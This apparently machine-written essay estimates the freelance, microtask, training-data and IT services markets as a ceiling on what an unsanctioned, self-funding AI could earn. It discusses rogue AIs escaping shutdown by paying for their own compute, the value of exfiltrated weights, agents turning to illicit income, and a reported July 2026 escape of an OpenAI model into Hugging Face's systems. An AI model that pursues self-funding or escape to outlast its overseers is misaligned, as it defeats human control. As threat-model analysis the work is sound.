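# The size of online freelance and digital service markets as a ceiling on what an unsanctioned AI could earn

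## The question and the method of estimating

An unsanctioned AI is an AI system that acts and holds resources without permission from its developer or any lawful owner. Writers on AI risk usually use "rogue AI" to mean much the same thing. Such a system needs computing power to keep running, and computing power costs money. One lawful-looking way to get money is to sell remote work, such as programming, design, translation or data labelling, which clients already buy online from people they never meet. The ceiling on what one such AI could earn from this work in a year is the total that all clients spend on it.

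Whether an AI is unsanctioned depends on permission. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments by AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools), distinguishes an agent's capability, meaning the tasks it can do and the tools it uses, from its authority, meaning the accounts and wallets it may use and the limits on what it may spend. An unsanctioned AI may be as capable as any licensed coding agent, but nobody has given it authority and no legal person takes responsibility for it. It "holds" money only in the sense of controlling it, for instance through the key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

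Income matters because it removes a way of stopping the system. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, point out that today's agents run on computing power and accounts that a human sponsor supplies, so the sponsor can end an agent by no longer paying. An agent that pays its own bills can outlast its sponsor's interest. (Some of the systems they describe would start out sanctioned, because a developer might release one on purpose and walk away.) They write the break-even condition as

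$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

where the left side is expected revenue over some period and the right side adds up the costs of running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts.

An AI would need little money to cover its own running costs. Qu and colleagues cite one system with a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week without a break. They also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned roughly $200 in a week. The earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post, and one good week is poor evidence of a steady income. Still, the sums are small enough that cost alone doesn't rule out self-funding. The ceiling is meant to show whether remote work could ever bring in enough to buy computing power in bulk, or political influence.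 An AI with $2 billion a year would be a different kind of problem from the nuisance of one living on $200 a week.

Interest in such questions grew after July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts the episode.

An AI selling remote work cannot earn more than the clients in its market spend, because every dollar a seller receives comes from a client. If those clients spend $1 billion in a year, the AI can earn at most $1 billion that year, no matter how fast it works, how little it charges or how many copies of it run.

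### Many cheap workers and one pool of money

The argument that an AI could earn large sums starts from the number of workers it could supply. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, supposes that a developer trains a human-level AI around 2036, using about 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations, and that one copy needs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to run. The computers used for training could then run copies for a combined 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, enough for several hundred million copies to work for one year each. Karnofsky compares that to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Because the copies can do human-level economic work, they can probably "make more money and buy or rent more hardware", according to Karnofsky, and so run more copies that earn more money.

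Karnofsky gives no income figure, and his essay discusses trading and research as routes to wealth, but not freelancing. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows the same reasoning but comes closer to describing remote jobs. In the post, agents become more reliable and cheaper to run until an agent can finish paid work for less than the work brings in. After that, presumably, every further copy adds profit.

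Estimating an AI's income by giving every copy a salary assumes that clients will hire however many workers are on offer. At an ordinary salary of $50,000, 300 million copies would earn $15 trillion a year. But in a market where clients spend $10 billion a year (an invented figure), the same copies would earn about $33 a year each, even if they won all of it. The assumption may be roughly fair for research or new inventions, since the copies could be making things nobody sells yet. It isn't fair for existing remote work, because the copies would be competing for orders that clients were already placing.

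People usually expect a rogue AI to earn less than its abilities suggest because it would face competition and distrust. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021), a short essay that Mark Xu wrote from interviews with Carl Shulman, covers both obstacles. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do.) Xu and Shulman imagine a company that spends $1 trillion on training an AI, which then escapes with a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company begins with between a hundred and a million times the AI's resources, so if resources alone decided the outcome, the AI wouldn't get far.

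Xu and Shulman think the bank balance is the wrong thing to compare. Someone who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million has 0.01% of its money, but if they also know its trading strategies they may carry off something closer to 10% of its value. The escaped AI is in that position, because it can offer its weights to a rival firm. To price them, Xu and Shulman suppose that a monopoly on the AI's services is worth one to three times the training cost, that price competition from a second firm halves the available profits, and that the second firm wins 10% to 50% of the market. Loyalty to the first firm, legal action over stolen property and distrust of a rogue AI could all lower that share. They arrive at a value between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion. (Applying both discounts at the top end as well as the bottom gives $750 billion, so the upper figure seems to leave one out.)

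The essay includes the discounts but still concludes that a rogue AGI would embody a non-trivial fraction of the world's wealth, so it does not support the argument that rogue systems would stay poor.

Xu and Shulman's essay offers a way of calculating, though its discounts probably reduce earnings from labor much more than earnings from selling model weights. Selling weights takes one deal with one buyer, who gets something that would otherwise cost a trillion dollars to make. Selling labor takes thousands of small deals, and in each of them the client can hire a human or rent a licensed AI from a known company instead. In the comments under the essay, Ben Pace objected that a second seller can cut profits by far more than half, since each can undercut the other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu agreed that theory supports this, but had looked briefly for data on what happens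 in practice and found none. For remote work, much of the disagreement about how rich an unsanctioned AI could get is about how far competition would cut its profits.

### The formula

The estimate takes one market at a time and starts from what clients spend there in a year:

gross income = yearly spending × open share × deliverable share × capture share × price factor

net income = gross income × (1 − take rate) − cost of doing the work

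Yearly spending is the money that clients actually paid. For a freelance platform, the right figure is the gross services volume, the total that clients pay through the platform before it takes its share. The fraction it keeps is the take rate. The platform's own revenue comes mainly from this share, so it is much smaller than the gross services volume. Using revenue in the formula would leave out the money that goes to sellers.

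The open share is the fraction of that spending that could go to an unknown remote seller. It excludes work that requires a licence, a security clearance, an in-person visit or a long relationship. Identity rules lower it further. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems in commerce by AI agents, observes that financial firms' customer verification rules assume a human account holder, and that nobody has settled who the "customer" is when an agent transacts independently. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes that firms check which legal person ultimately stands behind each agent. An unsanctioned AI could not truthfully name one, so wide adoption of such checks would shrink its open share. A change in the law could instead increase the share. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article, argues for letting AIs make contracts and hold property, as corporations do.

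The deliverable share is the fraction of open work, by value, that an AI can complete to a client's standard. An AI might complete nine jobs out of ten and still miss most of the money if the tenth is worth more than the other nine combined. Benchmarks often count jobs instead of value. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, reports an automation rate, which is the percentage of projects where judges find the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's. This rate is a useful stand-in for the deliverable share, but it doesn't weight projects by value.

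The capture share is the fraction of open and deliverable work that one actor wins. A thousand copies of an AI count as one actor if they work toward a common purpose and pool their money. If each copy works for itself, they count as a thousand actors competing with each other for orders.

Noever and McKee (2025), in *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, tested language models on programming and data-analysis tasks modelled on freelance jobs. They reported "freelance earnings" of about $1.52 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.49 million for GPT-4o-mini, $1.33 million for Qwen 2.5 and $0.70 million for Mistral. No client paid these amounts. Noever and McKee gave each task a predicted price and added up the prices of the tasks each model solved. The four totals come to about $5 million, but this sum counts a task once for each model that solved it, while a real client would pay for it only once. The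 figures describe work the models could deliver and don't measure how much of it any one model would win against the others and human bidders.

The last factor is the price factor, which is the price after the new seller enters divided by the price before. A factor of 0.8 means that prices have fallen by a fifth. The price factor depends on the capture share, because a newcomer who wants a large part of a market generally has to undercut existing sellers, who may then cut their own prices. Combining a capture share of 50% with a price factor of 1 means assuming that the new seller can take half the market without prices falling.

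In a hypothetical market, clients spend $1 billion a year, the open share is 40%, and the AI can deliver half of the open work. That leaves $200 million, before the platform takes its 15% cut.

| | AI captures 10% | AI captures 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Work won, at the old prices | $20 million | $100 million |
| Price factor | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gross income | $16 million | $30 million |
| Platform's part | $2.4 million | $4.5 million |
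| Cost of doing the work | $3.6 million | $18 million |
| Net income | $10 million | $7.5 million |

In the second column, the AI does five times as much work but ends up with less money, because its costs rise with the amount of work while the price of each job has dropped. The numbers are invented, and with a price factor of 0.5 the AI would have netted more from the larger share. In both columns, though, the AI nets 1% or less of what clients spend.

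Multiplying the shares works only if each one is measured on the work left after the previous step. For example, if the jobs open to strangers are mostly simple, an AI can deliver a larger fraction of them than of the whole market, so a deliverable share measured on the whole market will be too low.

The formula also holds the amount of work fixed. When prices fall, clients may order more. If the quantity rises by more than one percent for each one percent drop in price, total spending grows, and the ceiling must rise with it.

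### Getting the spending figure right

A mistake in yearly spending passes straight through to the result, and some of the likeliest mistakes are large.

Companies that run freelance platforms often publish an addressable market, meaning all the spending they might one day compete for. It can include wages that firms now pay to permanent staff and fees they pay to consultancies, on the theory that some of this work could eventually move to freelancers. Companies have good reason to show investors a large figure. But an AI looking for work on a platform this year can earn only from what clients spend there this year. The addressable market is usually far larger than that spending, so using it in the formula inflates the ceiling by the same multiple.

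Headcounts are also a misleading measure of market size, because some people who register on a platform never get a job, others work a few hours a month, and one person may have accounts on several sites. Multiplying registrations by a full-time wage therefore overstates what clients spend. Counting AIs can lead to the same error. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a work of fiction in the form of a forecast, describes about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, with 70% of them devoted to earning money by legal and illegal means. Even if that had come true, a count of those 70,000 AIs would measure how much labor was on offer, but not what clients would pay for it.

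Adding market figures together can also count the same spending twice. Suppose a firm pays a software agency $100, and the agency pays a freelancer $60 through a platform for part of the job. A survey of outsourcing records $100, and the platform's gross services volume records $60. Adding them gives $160, but the firm spent only $100. If a wider outsourcing total already includes a platform's volume, the estimate should use the wider total alone, or subtract the platform's volume from it before adding the two.

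### Income outside the formula

These estimates bound only income from labor. They don't limit what an AI could steal, make by trading or receive as gifts, and they leave out the sale of weights that Xu and Shulman have in mind. Those omissions could easily matter more than any error in the shares. Qu and colleagues write that most agents that already hold their own cryptocurrency wallets rely on a single source of money, typically issuing meme coins, which are speculative tokens with no underlying business. A count of freelance spending would miss that income. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent set to maximize revenue may find that illicit work pays far better than lawful work. A low ceiling on lawful income would, if anything, make that more likely.

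## Counting spending on freelance and microtask platforms

The count can start with Upwork and Fiverr, which are publicly traded and report their results every quarter. Upwork, in the United States, runs a site where clients post jobs and hire freelancers or small agencies, by the hour or at a fixed price. Fiverr, in Israel, runs a site where sellers list services, such as designing a logo or making a product video, and buyers order them. Clients spent about $4.8 billion through the two sites together in the year to September 2026.

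### Upwork

Upwork reports its gross services volume directly, so the work is mostly addition. Upwork (2026) announced $914 million for the third quarter of 2026. In August, Upwork (2026) had reported $966.4 million for the second quarter and $1,952.5 million for the first half of the year, which leaves $986.0 million for the first quarter. The remaining piece is the fourth quarter of 2025, which Upwork (2026) put at $1,020.3 million. In millions of dollars:

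$$1{,}020.3 + 986.0 + 966.4 + 914 \approx 3{,}887$$

So clients spent about $3.9 billion in twelve months. (The $1.3 trillion "market opportunity" that Upwork also advertises is a forecast of its addressable market in 2028, and is more than 300 times larger.)

Upwork's volume for the four quarters to June 2026 is consistent with its figure for spending per client. The volume came to $3,990 million, including the $1,017.7 million that Upwork (2025) reported for the third quarter of 2025. Dividing the four-quarter total by the 763,000 clients active at the end of June gives $5,230 each, the same average that Upwork published. By September the average had risen to $5,418. Dividing the newer yearly total by that average gives about 717,000 clients, down from 794,000 a year earlier.

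Upwork's revenue over the same four quarters was about $772 million, or 19.9% of gross services volume, which leaves roughly $3.1 billion for sellers. That percentage is an average, not the commission on each job, and it includes revenue from advertising, subscriptions and "Connects", credits that freelancers use to bid for work. A seller who bids often and rarely wins could lose well over a fifth of their earnings to Upwork.

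Some of the $3.9 billion isn't freelancing in the usual sense. Upwork's subsidiary Lifted supplies and pays temporary staff for large companies, and sometimes acts as "employer of record", formally employing a worker the client has chosen. Wages paid this way count toward gross services volume, although the jobs weren't open to outside bids. Upwork has agreed to buy WorkMotion, another employer of record, and expects Lifted's volume to grow by more than 30% in 2026 with WorkMotion included. The reported total could therefore rise in 2027 even if clients order no more freelance work.

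### Fiverr

Fiverr had 2.4 million active buyers in the year to September 2026, and they spent an average of $373 each, according to *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026). That comes to $895 million, but the number of buyers is rounded. Fiverr (2025) counted 3.297 million buyers a year earlier, and the 25.8% fall that Edgeman reports would bring that to 2.446 million, so a better estimate is $912 million.

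Dividing marketplace revenue by the take rate should give the same total as multiplying the number of buyers by spending per buyer, as long as the figures cover the same period. For calendar 2025, Fiverr (2026) reported marketplace revenue of $297.5 million and a take rate of 27.7%, which imply $1,074 million of spending. Its 3.135 million buyers spent an average of $342 each, or $1,072 million in total.

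The two methods give different totals for the latest quarter. Marketplace revenue was $55.4 million and the take rate was 28.2%, so buyers spent about $196 million in three months. Four such quarters would make $786 million, 14% less than the $912 million from counting buyers. The totals differ because Fiverr's buyer count and average spend cover a full year, including the last quarter of 2025, when marketplace revenue was $71.5 million. Multiplying the latest quarter by four assumes that every quarter was as weak. The take rate also covers twelve months, but it changes too little to affect the result much. The $912 million figure is the better record of what buyers spent over the year, though $786 million is probably a better guide to 2027.

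Starting from Fiverr's total revenue, which was $90.9 million for the quarter, would be a much worse error. That total includes $35.5 million of "services" revenue, much of it from AutoDS, a subsidiary that sells software to online shopkeepers. Dividing all $90.9 million by the take rate and multiplying by four gives nearly $1.3 billion, which is about 64% too high.

Fiverr's buyers mostly place small orders. Projects of $1,000 or more made up only 16% of the value of its completed projects. Upwork has fewer than a quarter of the two companies' combined buyers but about four fifths of their combined spending.

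After platform fees, sellers on the two sites earn a combined $3.8 billion or so a year. To earn $2 billion a year from them, an AI would have to win more than half of all the work at current prices.

### A falling total

The count has a date on it, because both platforms are shrinking.

| Quarter | Upwork, gross services volume | Fiverr, marketplace revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1,018 million | $73.6 million |
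| Fourth, 2025 | $1,020 million | $71.5 million |
| First, 2026 | $986 million | about $67 million |
| Second, 2026 | $966 million | $63.1 million |
| Third, 2026 | $914 million | $55.4 million |

The second-quarter figure for Fiverr comes from CTech (2026), an Israeli business news site. The first-quarter figure is an inference from yearly spending. Spending of $912 million at a 28.2% take rate implies $257 million of marketplace revenue over four quarters, and the other three quarters account for $190 million of that.

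At the end of 2025, Upwork's volume was still growing slightly, and Fiverr's marketplace revenue was falling by less than 3% a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Upwork's volume was 10% lower than a year earlier, and Fiverr's marketplace revenue was almost 25% lower.

Average spending per client can rise while total spending falls, because the average goes up when the smallest customers leave, even if those who stay spend no more. On Fiverr, the average rose nearly 13% over the year, but the platform lost about 850,000 buyers and total spending fell by 16%. Upwork's average rose 8%. Both companies present the rise as a move toward larger and more valuable work, and there is evidence for that on Upwork, where the number of contracts worth $100,000 or more grew by 7%.

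Fast-growing product lines can be misleading in the same way. Upwork's volume from Business Plus, a plan for smaller firms, grew by 132% in a year but makes up only 8% of the total, or about $73 million in the quarter. Excluding Business Plus, Upwork's volume fell by about 15% over the same year. That slightly overstates the weakness elsewhere, since most Business Plus clients had spent money on Upwork before and may have switched plans.

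Upwork also says that volume from jobs started through its connection for AI agents, which lets an agent post a job or look for freelancers, grew by more than 150% from September to October. Fiverr reports that spending by first-time buyers who arrived through AI tools rose about 64% in a quarter. Neither company gives dollar amounts, so this spending can't be counted separately, but any that occurred before the end of September is already in the totals.

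Reported quarterly results are a better measure of spending than company forecasts. In February 2026, Upwork expected its gross services volume to grow by 4% to 6% over the year and its revenue to reach $835 million to $850 million. Six months later it had cut the revenue forecast to between $730 million and $750 million. Fiverr began the year forecasting revenue of $380 million to $420 million and repeated that forecast in April (Fiverr, 2026). It then reported that second-quarter revenue was down 10% on the year and that low-priced work had declined faster than it expected (Fiverr, 2026). By the end of July, it had issued new forecasts and blamed AI and weaker web traffic (Fiverr, 2026). Managers at both companies can see every order on their own sites, yet they misjudged revenue a few months ahead, so an outsider's projection for 2027 needs wide margins of error.

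### Platforms that publish less

Freelancer.com is much smaller than Upwork. Its parent, a listed Australian company, also owns Escrow.com, which holds buyers' money during sales of items such as domain names and cars. Those payments aren't spending on remote work, so an estimate should use the freelance marketplace's volume rather than the group's. An allowance of $0.1 billion a year is probably about right.

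Spending on platforms in China, Japan and Russia is harder to count. Zhubajie, one of the largest Chinese sites, sells company registration, trademark filing and bookkeeping as well as design and programming, so even an exact total for the site would include more than freelancing. The sums could still matter. If 10 billion yuan a year passed through the site (an illustrative figure), that would add about $1.4 billion. CrowdWorks and Lancers, the best-known Japanese platforms, run ordinary online marketplaces but also place engineers with companies for months at a time, which is closer to staffing. Fifty billion yen of such business would come to about a third of a billion dollars. Russian sites such as Kwork and FL.ru serve a mostly domestic market that payment sanctions have partly cut off from foreign clients.

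Many Western platforms, including Toptal and Malt, are private companies with no duty to publish quarterly volumes. Some spending also does not appear in any platform's accounts. A client who finds a good freelancer on Upwork can pay directly next time, saving both of them the fees. The platforms' terms restrict this, which suggests that it happens often enough to worry them. Nobody knows how much money moves this way. This spending matters less to an upper bound on an unknown seller's income than its size might suggest, because these clients pay directly only once they trust the freelancer.

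Upwork and Fiverr report how much clients spend, but their quarterly results don't separate spending on new sellers from spending on established ones. If most of the $4.8 billion goes to freelancers with long records of good reviews, or to people the client has hired before, a newcomer is competing for much less than the total.

Adding platforms together also counts some money twice, as when a freelancer who wins a $2,000 website job on Upwork buys a $100 logo for the site on Fiverr. Such orders are probably a small fraction of the total, and they make the count too high, which is the safer error for a ceiling.

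### From a few platforms to the whole market

Most platforms publish no comparable figures, so anyone estimating a world total has to add up the volumes of those that do and divide by the share of the market they are assumed to hold. *The Global Opportunity in Online Outsourcing* (Kuek et al., 2015), a study for the World Bank, put the market at about $2 billion in 2013, assuming that the three largest platforms held half of it.

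Spending on Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com totaled about $4.9 billion in the year to September 2026. If these three platforms hold half the market, the whole market is about $9.8 billion.

The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that the three leading platforms account for half of the total. Kuek and colleagues were describing a young industry in which Zhubajie was one of the three leaders, and a different three may not hold the same share thirteen years later. The estimate is also very sensitive to this assumption. If the share is one third, the same $4.9 billion implies a total of $14.7 billion.

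Kuek and colleagues expected the market to reach $15 billion to $25 billion by 2020. For it to be worth even $15 billion now, six years later, the three platforms would have to hold only a third of it, and for $25 billion, only a fifth. The forecast may have been right if unlisted and regional platforms grew very large, but the listed companies' accounts give it little support.

To get a low total, one can start with the three platforms' latest quarter and add as little as possible for the rest of the market. For a high total, one can use their full-year figures and assume that they hold only a third of the market.

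| Yearly spending, in billions | Low | If the three hold half | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork | $3.7 | $3.9 | $3.9 |
| Fiverr | $0.8 | $0.9 | $0.9 |
| Freelancer.com | $0.1 | $0.1 | $0.1 |
| All other platforms | $0.5 | $4.9 | $9.8 |
| Total | about $5 | about $10 | about $15 |

The low total is useful as a lower bound, but it is almost certainly too low because it allows only half a billion dollars for China, Japan, Russia and every private platform in Europe and America. The high total is correct only if the other platforms handle two and a half times as much money as Upwork.

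The number of platforms helps to judge these assumptions. *Working Without Borders* (World Bank, 2023) found 545 online gig work platforms worldwide. If 542 of them share the "all other" row, each handles an average of $0.9 million a year in the low case, $9 million in the middle case and $18 million in the high case. An average of $18 million is possible, since a few large Chinese and European sites could account for most of the spending. But the typical regional platform is surely much smaller, so $10 billion looks more likely than $15 billion.

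### So many workers, so little money

*Working Without Borders* also estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work. Spending of $10 billion a year would average between $23 and $65 per person, before platform fees.

The worker count looks too high for the amount of spending counted mainly because most of these people earn almost nothing, and less because either count is wrong. *How Many Online Workers Are There in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) estimated that freelance platforms had 163 million registered profiles. Only about a tenth of those had ever won a job through the platform, and only a few million had finished ten jobs or earned $1,000.

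If $10 billion goes mainly to five million people, each brings in about $2,000 a year on average. That is believable for work that many people do in the evenings or between other jobs, often in countries with low wages. Earnings also vary widely, with some programmers earning a full professional income on Upwork while most sellers earn very little.

The worker estimate also covers more than the spending estimate does. The World Bank's definition of online gig work includes microtasks as well as freelancing, and someone who labels pictures for an hour a month can count as a worker. Adding microtask spending to the spending estimate would make the two more comparable, but judging by the next figures, the amount is too small to make much difference.

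There are far fewer buyers than workers. Upwork and Fiverr have about 3.2 million buyers between them, with some counted twice because they use both. Even if all the other platforms together had twice that many, there would still be at least sixteen workers for every buyer.

### Microtasks

A microtask is a job that takes seconds or minutes, such as tagging a photograph, transcribing a receipt or answering a survey. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is the oldest large marketplace for this work. Prolific recruits people mainly for academic and market research, and increasingly for testing AI systems. Toloka, which began inside the Russian internet company Yandex, and Appen, an Australian company, supply large numbers of workers to label data.

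Amazon doesn't publish what clients spend on Mechanical Turk, but two older studies allow a rough calculation. *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) estimated that 2,000 to 5,000 people were working on the site at any given moment. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) found from records of 3.8 million tasks that workers earned a median of about $2 an hour and a mean of slightly over $3.

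If 2,000 people are working at any given time for $2 an hour, their pay over the 8,760 hours in a year comes to $35 million. With 5,000 people at $3.13 an hour, it comes to $137 million. Amazon charges buyers a fee of 20% on top of that pay, or 40% for tasks that ten or more people do, so buyers would have spent roughly $40 million to $190 million a year.

Both studies use data from the 2010s, and the site's activity may have changed greatly since. Still, the midpoint of that range, $115 million, is only about an eighth of Fiverr's volume. Allowing $0.5 billion for all microtask sites, excluding the large contracts to produce training data, seems generous. At $5 an hour, that would pay for 100 million hours of work, or about 50,000 people working full time for a year.

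### Paid work on training data

AI developers now spend far more on a newer kind of remote work, in which people compare a model's answers, write example solutions, set difficult problems and mark the model's attempts. Much of this work goes to specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, who are paid professional rates. Developers usually hire an intermediary to find the workers and check their output. Scale, Surge and Mercor are among the largest intermediaries.

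Training-data companies such as Surge count revenue differently from freelance marketplaces such as Fiverr. Fiverr books about $28 of every $100 a client spends as marketplace revenue, while Surge books the full $100 an AI developer spends and pays its workers out of it. Fiverr's revenue therefore understates what clients spend, and Surge's overstates what workers receive. Comparing their revenue directly would make the training-data business look several times larger, relative to freelancing, than it is when measured by what workers earn.

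Reuters reported in July 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Surge had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024 and Scale had $870 million. Appen's revenue that year was about $230 million, which brings the total for the three companies to about $2.1 billion. Neither Surge nor Scale publishes what it pays its workers, and some of Scale's revenue comes from software and government contracts. If between 50% and 70% of the $2.1 billion reached workers, they earned between $1.05 billion and $1.5 billion.

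Mercor announced in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, which is about $550 million a year. Adding that to the other figures gives total pay of $1.6 billion to $2 billion.

These figures are one to two years old and leave out smaller competitors. AI developers' budgets have grown quickly since, so yearly pay in late 2026 could well be twice as high, at around $4 billion. It could have grown less if developers have found ways to train models with fewer human judgments. Some intermediaries hire others to fill large orders, so the figures would count that money twice.

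Company valuations are no guide to how much workers can earn on a platform. In 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale, many times Scale's yearly revenue. A worker on the platform couldn't have earned any of that money, because it paid for ownership of the company.

Many buyers of microtasks and training data are paying for a human's work, which is a problem for an unsanctioned AI. A psychologist who runs a survey on Prolific wants to learn what people think, so a language model's answers are worthless for the study, however plausible they look. An AI developer collecting human judgments is in a similar position, because it can already generate as much model-written text as it likes for the price of the computing power. If the unsanctioned AI is a copy of the developer's own model, the developer would learn almost nothing new from its answers.

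Some money meant for human work already pays for machine output. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. The test was small, and summarising is an especially tempting task to give to a language model. But buyers who discover the practice have reason to tighten checks or stop buying, so this spending may fall if the practice becomes much more common.

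Some microtasks don't need a human. A firm that wants the total read off a scanned receipt, for example, cares only whether the number is right. It can usually run a licensed model for a fraction of a cent per receipt, so it has little reason to post the task on a marketplace.

For these reasons, microtasks and training data belong on a separate line from freelancing, with a much smaller open share. Counting the full $0.5 billion spent on microtasks and $4 billion paid to training-data workers would raise the high total from about $15 billion to a little over $19 billion.

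## Counting contract programming and other digital services

Clients buy most remote work outside freelance platforms. A bank that needs ten programmers for a year usually goes to a staffing agency or an outsourcing company, and a dentist who needs a website often hires whoever built a friend's. Clients spend about $10 billion a year on freelance platforms, while totals for these other ways of buying run from about $128 billion into the trillions. But most of that money goes to work an unknown seller has little chance of winning, so the larger totals are useful only with an estimate of the share such a seller could compete for.

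### Four wider totals

Contract and temporary IT staffing is the narrowest of these markets. An agency finds a programmer or network engineer, bills the client for the hours and pays the worker out of the bill. Ardell (2026), in *IT Staff Augmentation Market Outlook 2026*, quotes a figure of $37.7 billion for the United States in 2026 from the research firm Staffing Industry Analysts. Ardell co-founded a staffing company and admits to wanting the market to look healthy, but also warns that most published totals are about ten times as large. For the whole world, *IT Staffing* (2026), a market-research report, gives $127.75 billion. That would put 30% of the market in the United States, which is believable, though the two sources may define staffing differently. (US staffing of every kind comes to $180.2 billion, according to QX Global Group, but that includes nurses and warehouse workers.)

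The IT services market is much larger. It includes companies that build, install or run software and computer systems for clients, from small web agencies to multinationals such as Accenture and Infosys. The research company Gartner forecasts that spending on these services will be $1,557 billion in 2026 and $1,633 billion in 2027 (Gibson, 2026, *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*).

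In April, Gartner (2026) expected IT services to pass $1.87 trillion in 2026, about a fifth more than the $1.57 trillion it forecast in July (Gartner, 2026). The April figure included computers that clients rent from cloud companies, which the July forecast listed separately at $287 billion. Together, the two July figures make $1.857 trillion, so most of the apparent drop comes from the change of definition. Using the April total would count almost $300 billion of computer rental as work.

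Gartner also expects spending in the wider IT services market to grow by 4.4% in 2026, even though Upwork and Fiverr have been shrinking during the year.

The World Trade Organization's *Global Trade Outlook* (2026) puts exports of services delivered over computer networks at $5.26 trillion in 2025. Computer services account for about $1.22 trillion of trade, and much of the rest is finance, insurance, telecommunications, professional services and fees for using patents or brands. A lot of this money doesn't pay for labor. Even the computer-services figure includes large sums that American technology companies book through subsidiaries in Ireland. The total also leaves out domestic sales, such as a website that an Ohio agency builds for an Ohio shop.

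The statistic for "digitally deliverable" services covers every service that sellers could send over a network, whether or not they did. UNCTAD's *International trade* (2026), from the United Nations' trade and development body, treats it as an upper limit on digitally delivered trade.

The largest total is the pay of everyone who could do their job remotely. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used US government surveys about what people's jobs involve. They ruled out an occupation if the answers showed, for example, that most workers were outdoors every day or that operating vehicles was very important to the job. The remaining occupations, which they counted as possible to do at home, accounted for 37% of US jobs and 46% of US wages.

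World output is about $120 trillion a year, and a little over half of it goes to workers. Dingel and Neiman found that people can do a smaller share of jobs from home in poorer countries, so the US share of 46% is too high for the world. If a third of the world's labor income comes from such jobs, they pay about $20 trillion a year, though anything from $15 trillion to $25 trillion would be defensible.

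Barnett (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI, had a language model classify individual tasks instead of whole occupations, and also found that people could do about a third of them remotely. Barnett estimated that economic output could at least double if AI automated all of that work. That estimate covers what AI in general might add to the economy over time, not what employers would pay an outside seller this year.

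| Layer | Yearly total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT staffing | $128 billion (2026) | Contract and temporary IT workers supplied by agencies | *IT Staffing* |
| IT services | $1,557 billion (2026) | Building, installing and running systems for clients | Gartner, in Gibson |
| Digitally delivered exports | $5,260 billion (2025) | Services of all kinds sold across borders over networks | WTO |
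| Pay in jobs that people could do remotely | about $20,000 billion | Mostly wages of permanent employees | Judgement, from Dingel and Neiman's method |

### Upwork's $1.3 trillion

Upwork's estimate of its addressable market falls between Gartner's total for IT services and the far smaller total for IT staffing. The slides for Upwork's *Investor Day* (2025) put "contingent digital knowledge work", roughly computer-based work by people who aren't permanent employees, at $1.3 trillion. Companies with fewer than 500 employees account for $530 billion, larger companies for $650 billion and AI agents for $120 billion. An outside firm produced the estimate for Upwork, using data from sources including the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization.

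All three amounts are forecasts for 2028. This is easy to miss because Upwork's December hiring report (2025) describes how businesses "are hiring" in the $1.3 trillion market and gives the forecast year only in a footnote.

Most of the $120 billion for AI agents was still projected growth when Upwork published the figure. The slides show this market growing by more than 50% a year from 2025 to 2028, which implies that it was worth less than $36 billion in 2025. Clients would also pay much of the $120 billion to software companies for licensed products.

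Even without the agents, the total is about 300 times what clients spend through Upwork in a year, mainly because the study also counts work that companies buy in other ways. Large companies use staffing agencies and consultancies, often under multi-year contracts, and small ones hire people they know.

Upwork expected to win little of this money. On the day it presented the $1.3 trillion figure, Upwork (2025) forecast that its gross services volume would grow by 7% to 9% a year through 2028. That growth would take it from about $4 billion in 2025 to around $5 billion in 2028, or 0.4% of the $1.3 trillion market. Its volume has fallen since the forecast.

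Upwork also reported that skilled freelancers in the United States alone earned $1.5 trillion in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the study's smaller forecast for the whole world in 2028. Upwork surveyed 3,000 skilled workers and extrapolated using government data on professional and managerial occupations. Respondents themselves reported whether they had freelanced at any point in the previous twelve months. The total would be enough to pay 20 million people $75,000 each, so it appears to measure full professional incomes rather than what clients spend on jobs they advertise to strangers.

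Another reason for caution is that the following year's survey (Upwork, 2026) found that the share of skilled US workers who freelanced had jumped from 28% to 38%, while spending on Upwork fell over much the same period. Some freelancers may have found clients elsewhere, but such a large jump in one year could also come from changes in who answered the survey or how they defined freelancing.

A more useful figure comes from breaking the market into parts and estimating an open share for each.

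### Removing the double counting

The wider totals overlap. Suppose an American insurer pays an outsourcing company in India $100 to maintain its claims software. The company hires a contract programmer through an agency for $30, and the agency pays the programmer $22. Statistics on IT services and on exports each record $100, staffing statistics record $30, and wage statistics record $22. These add up to $252, but the insurer spent only $100.

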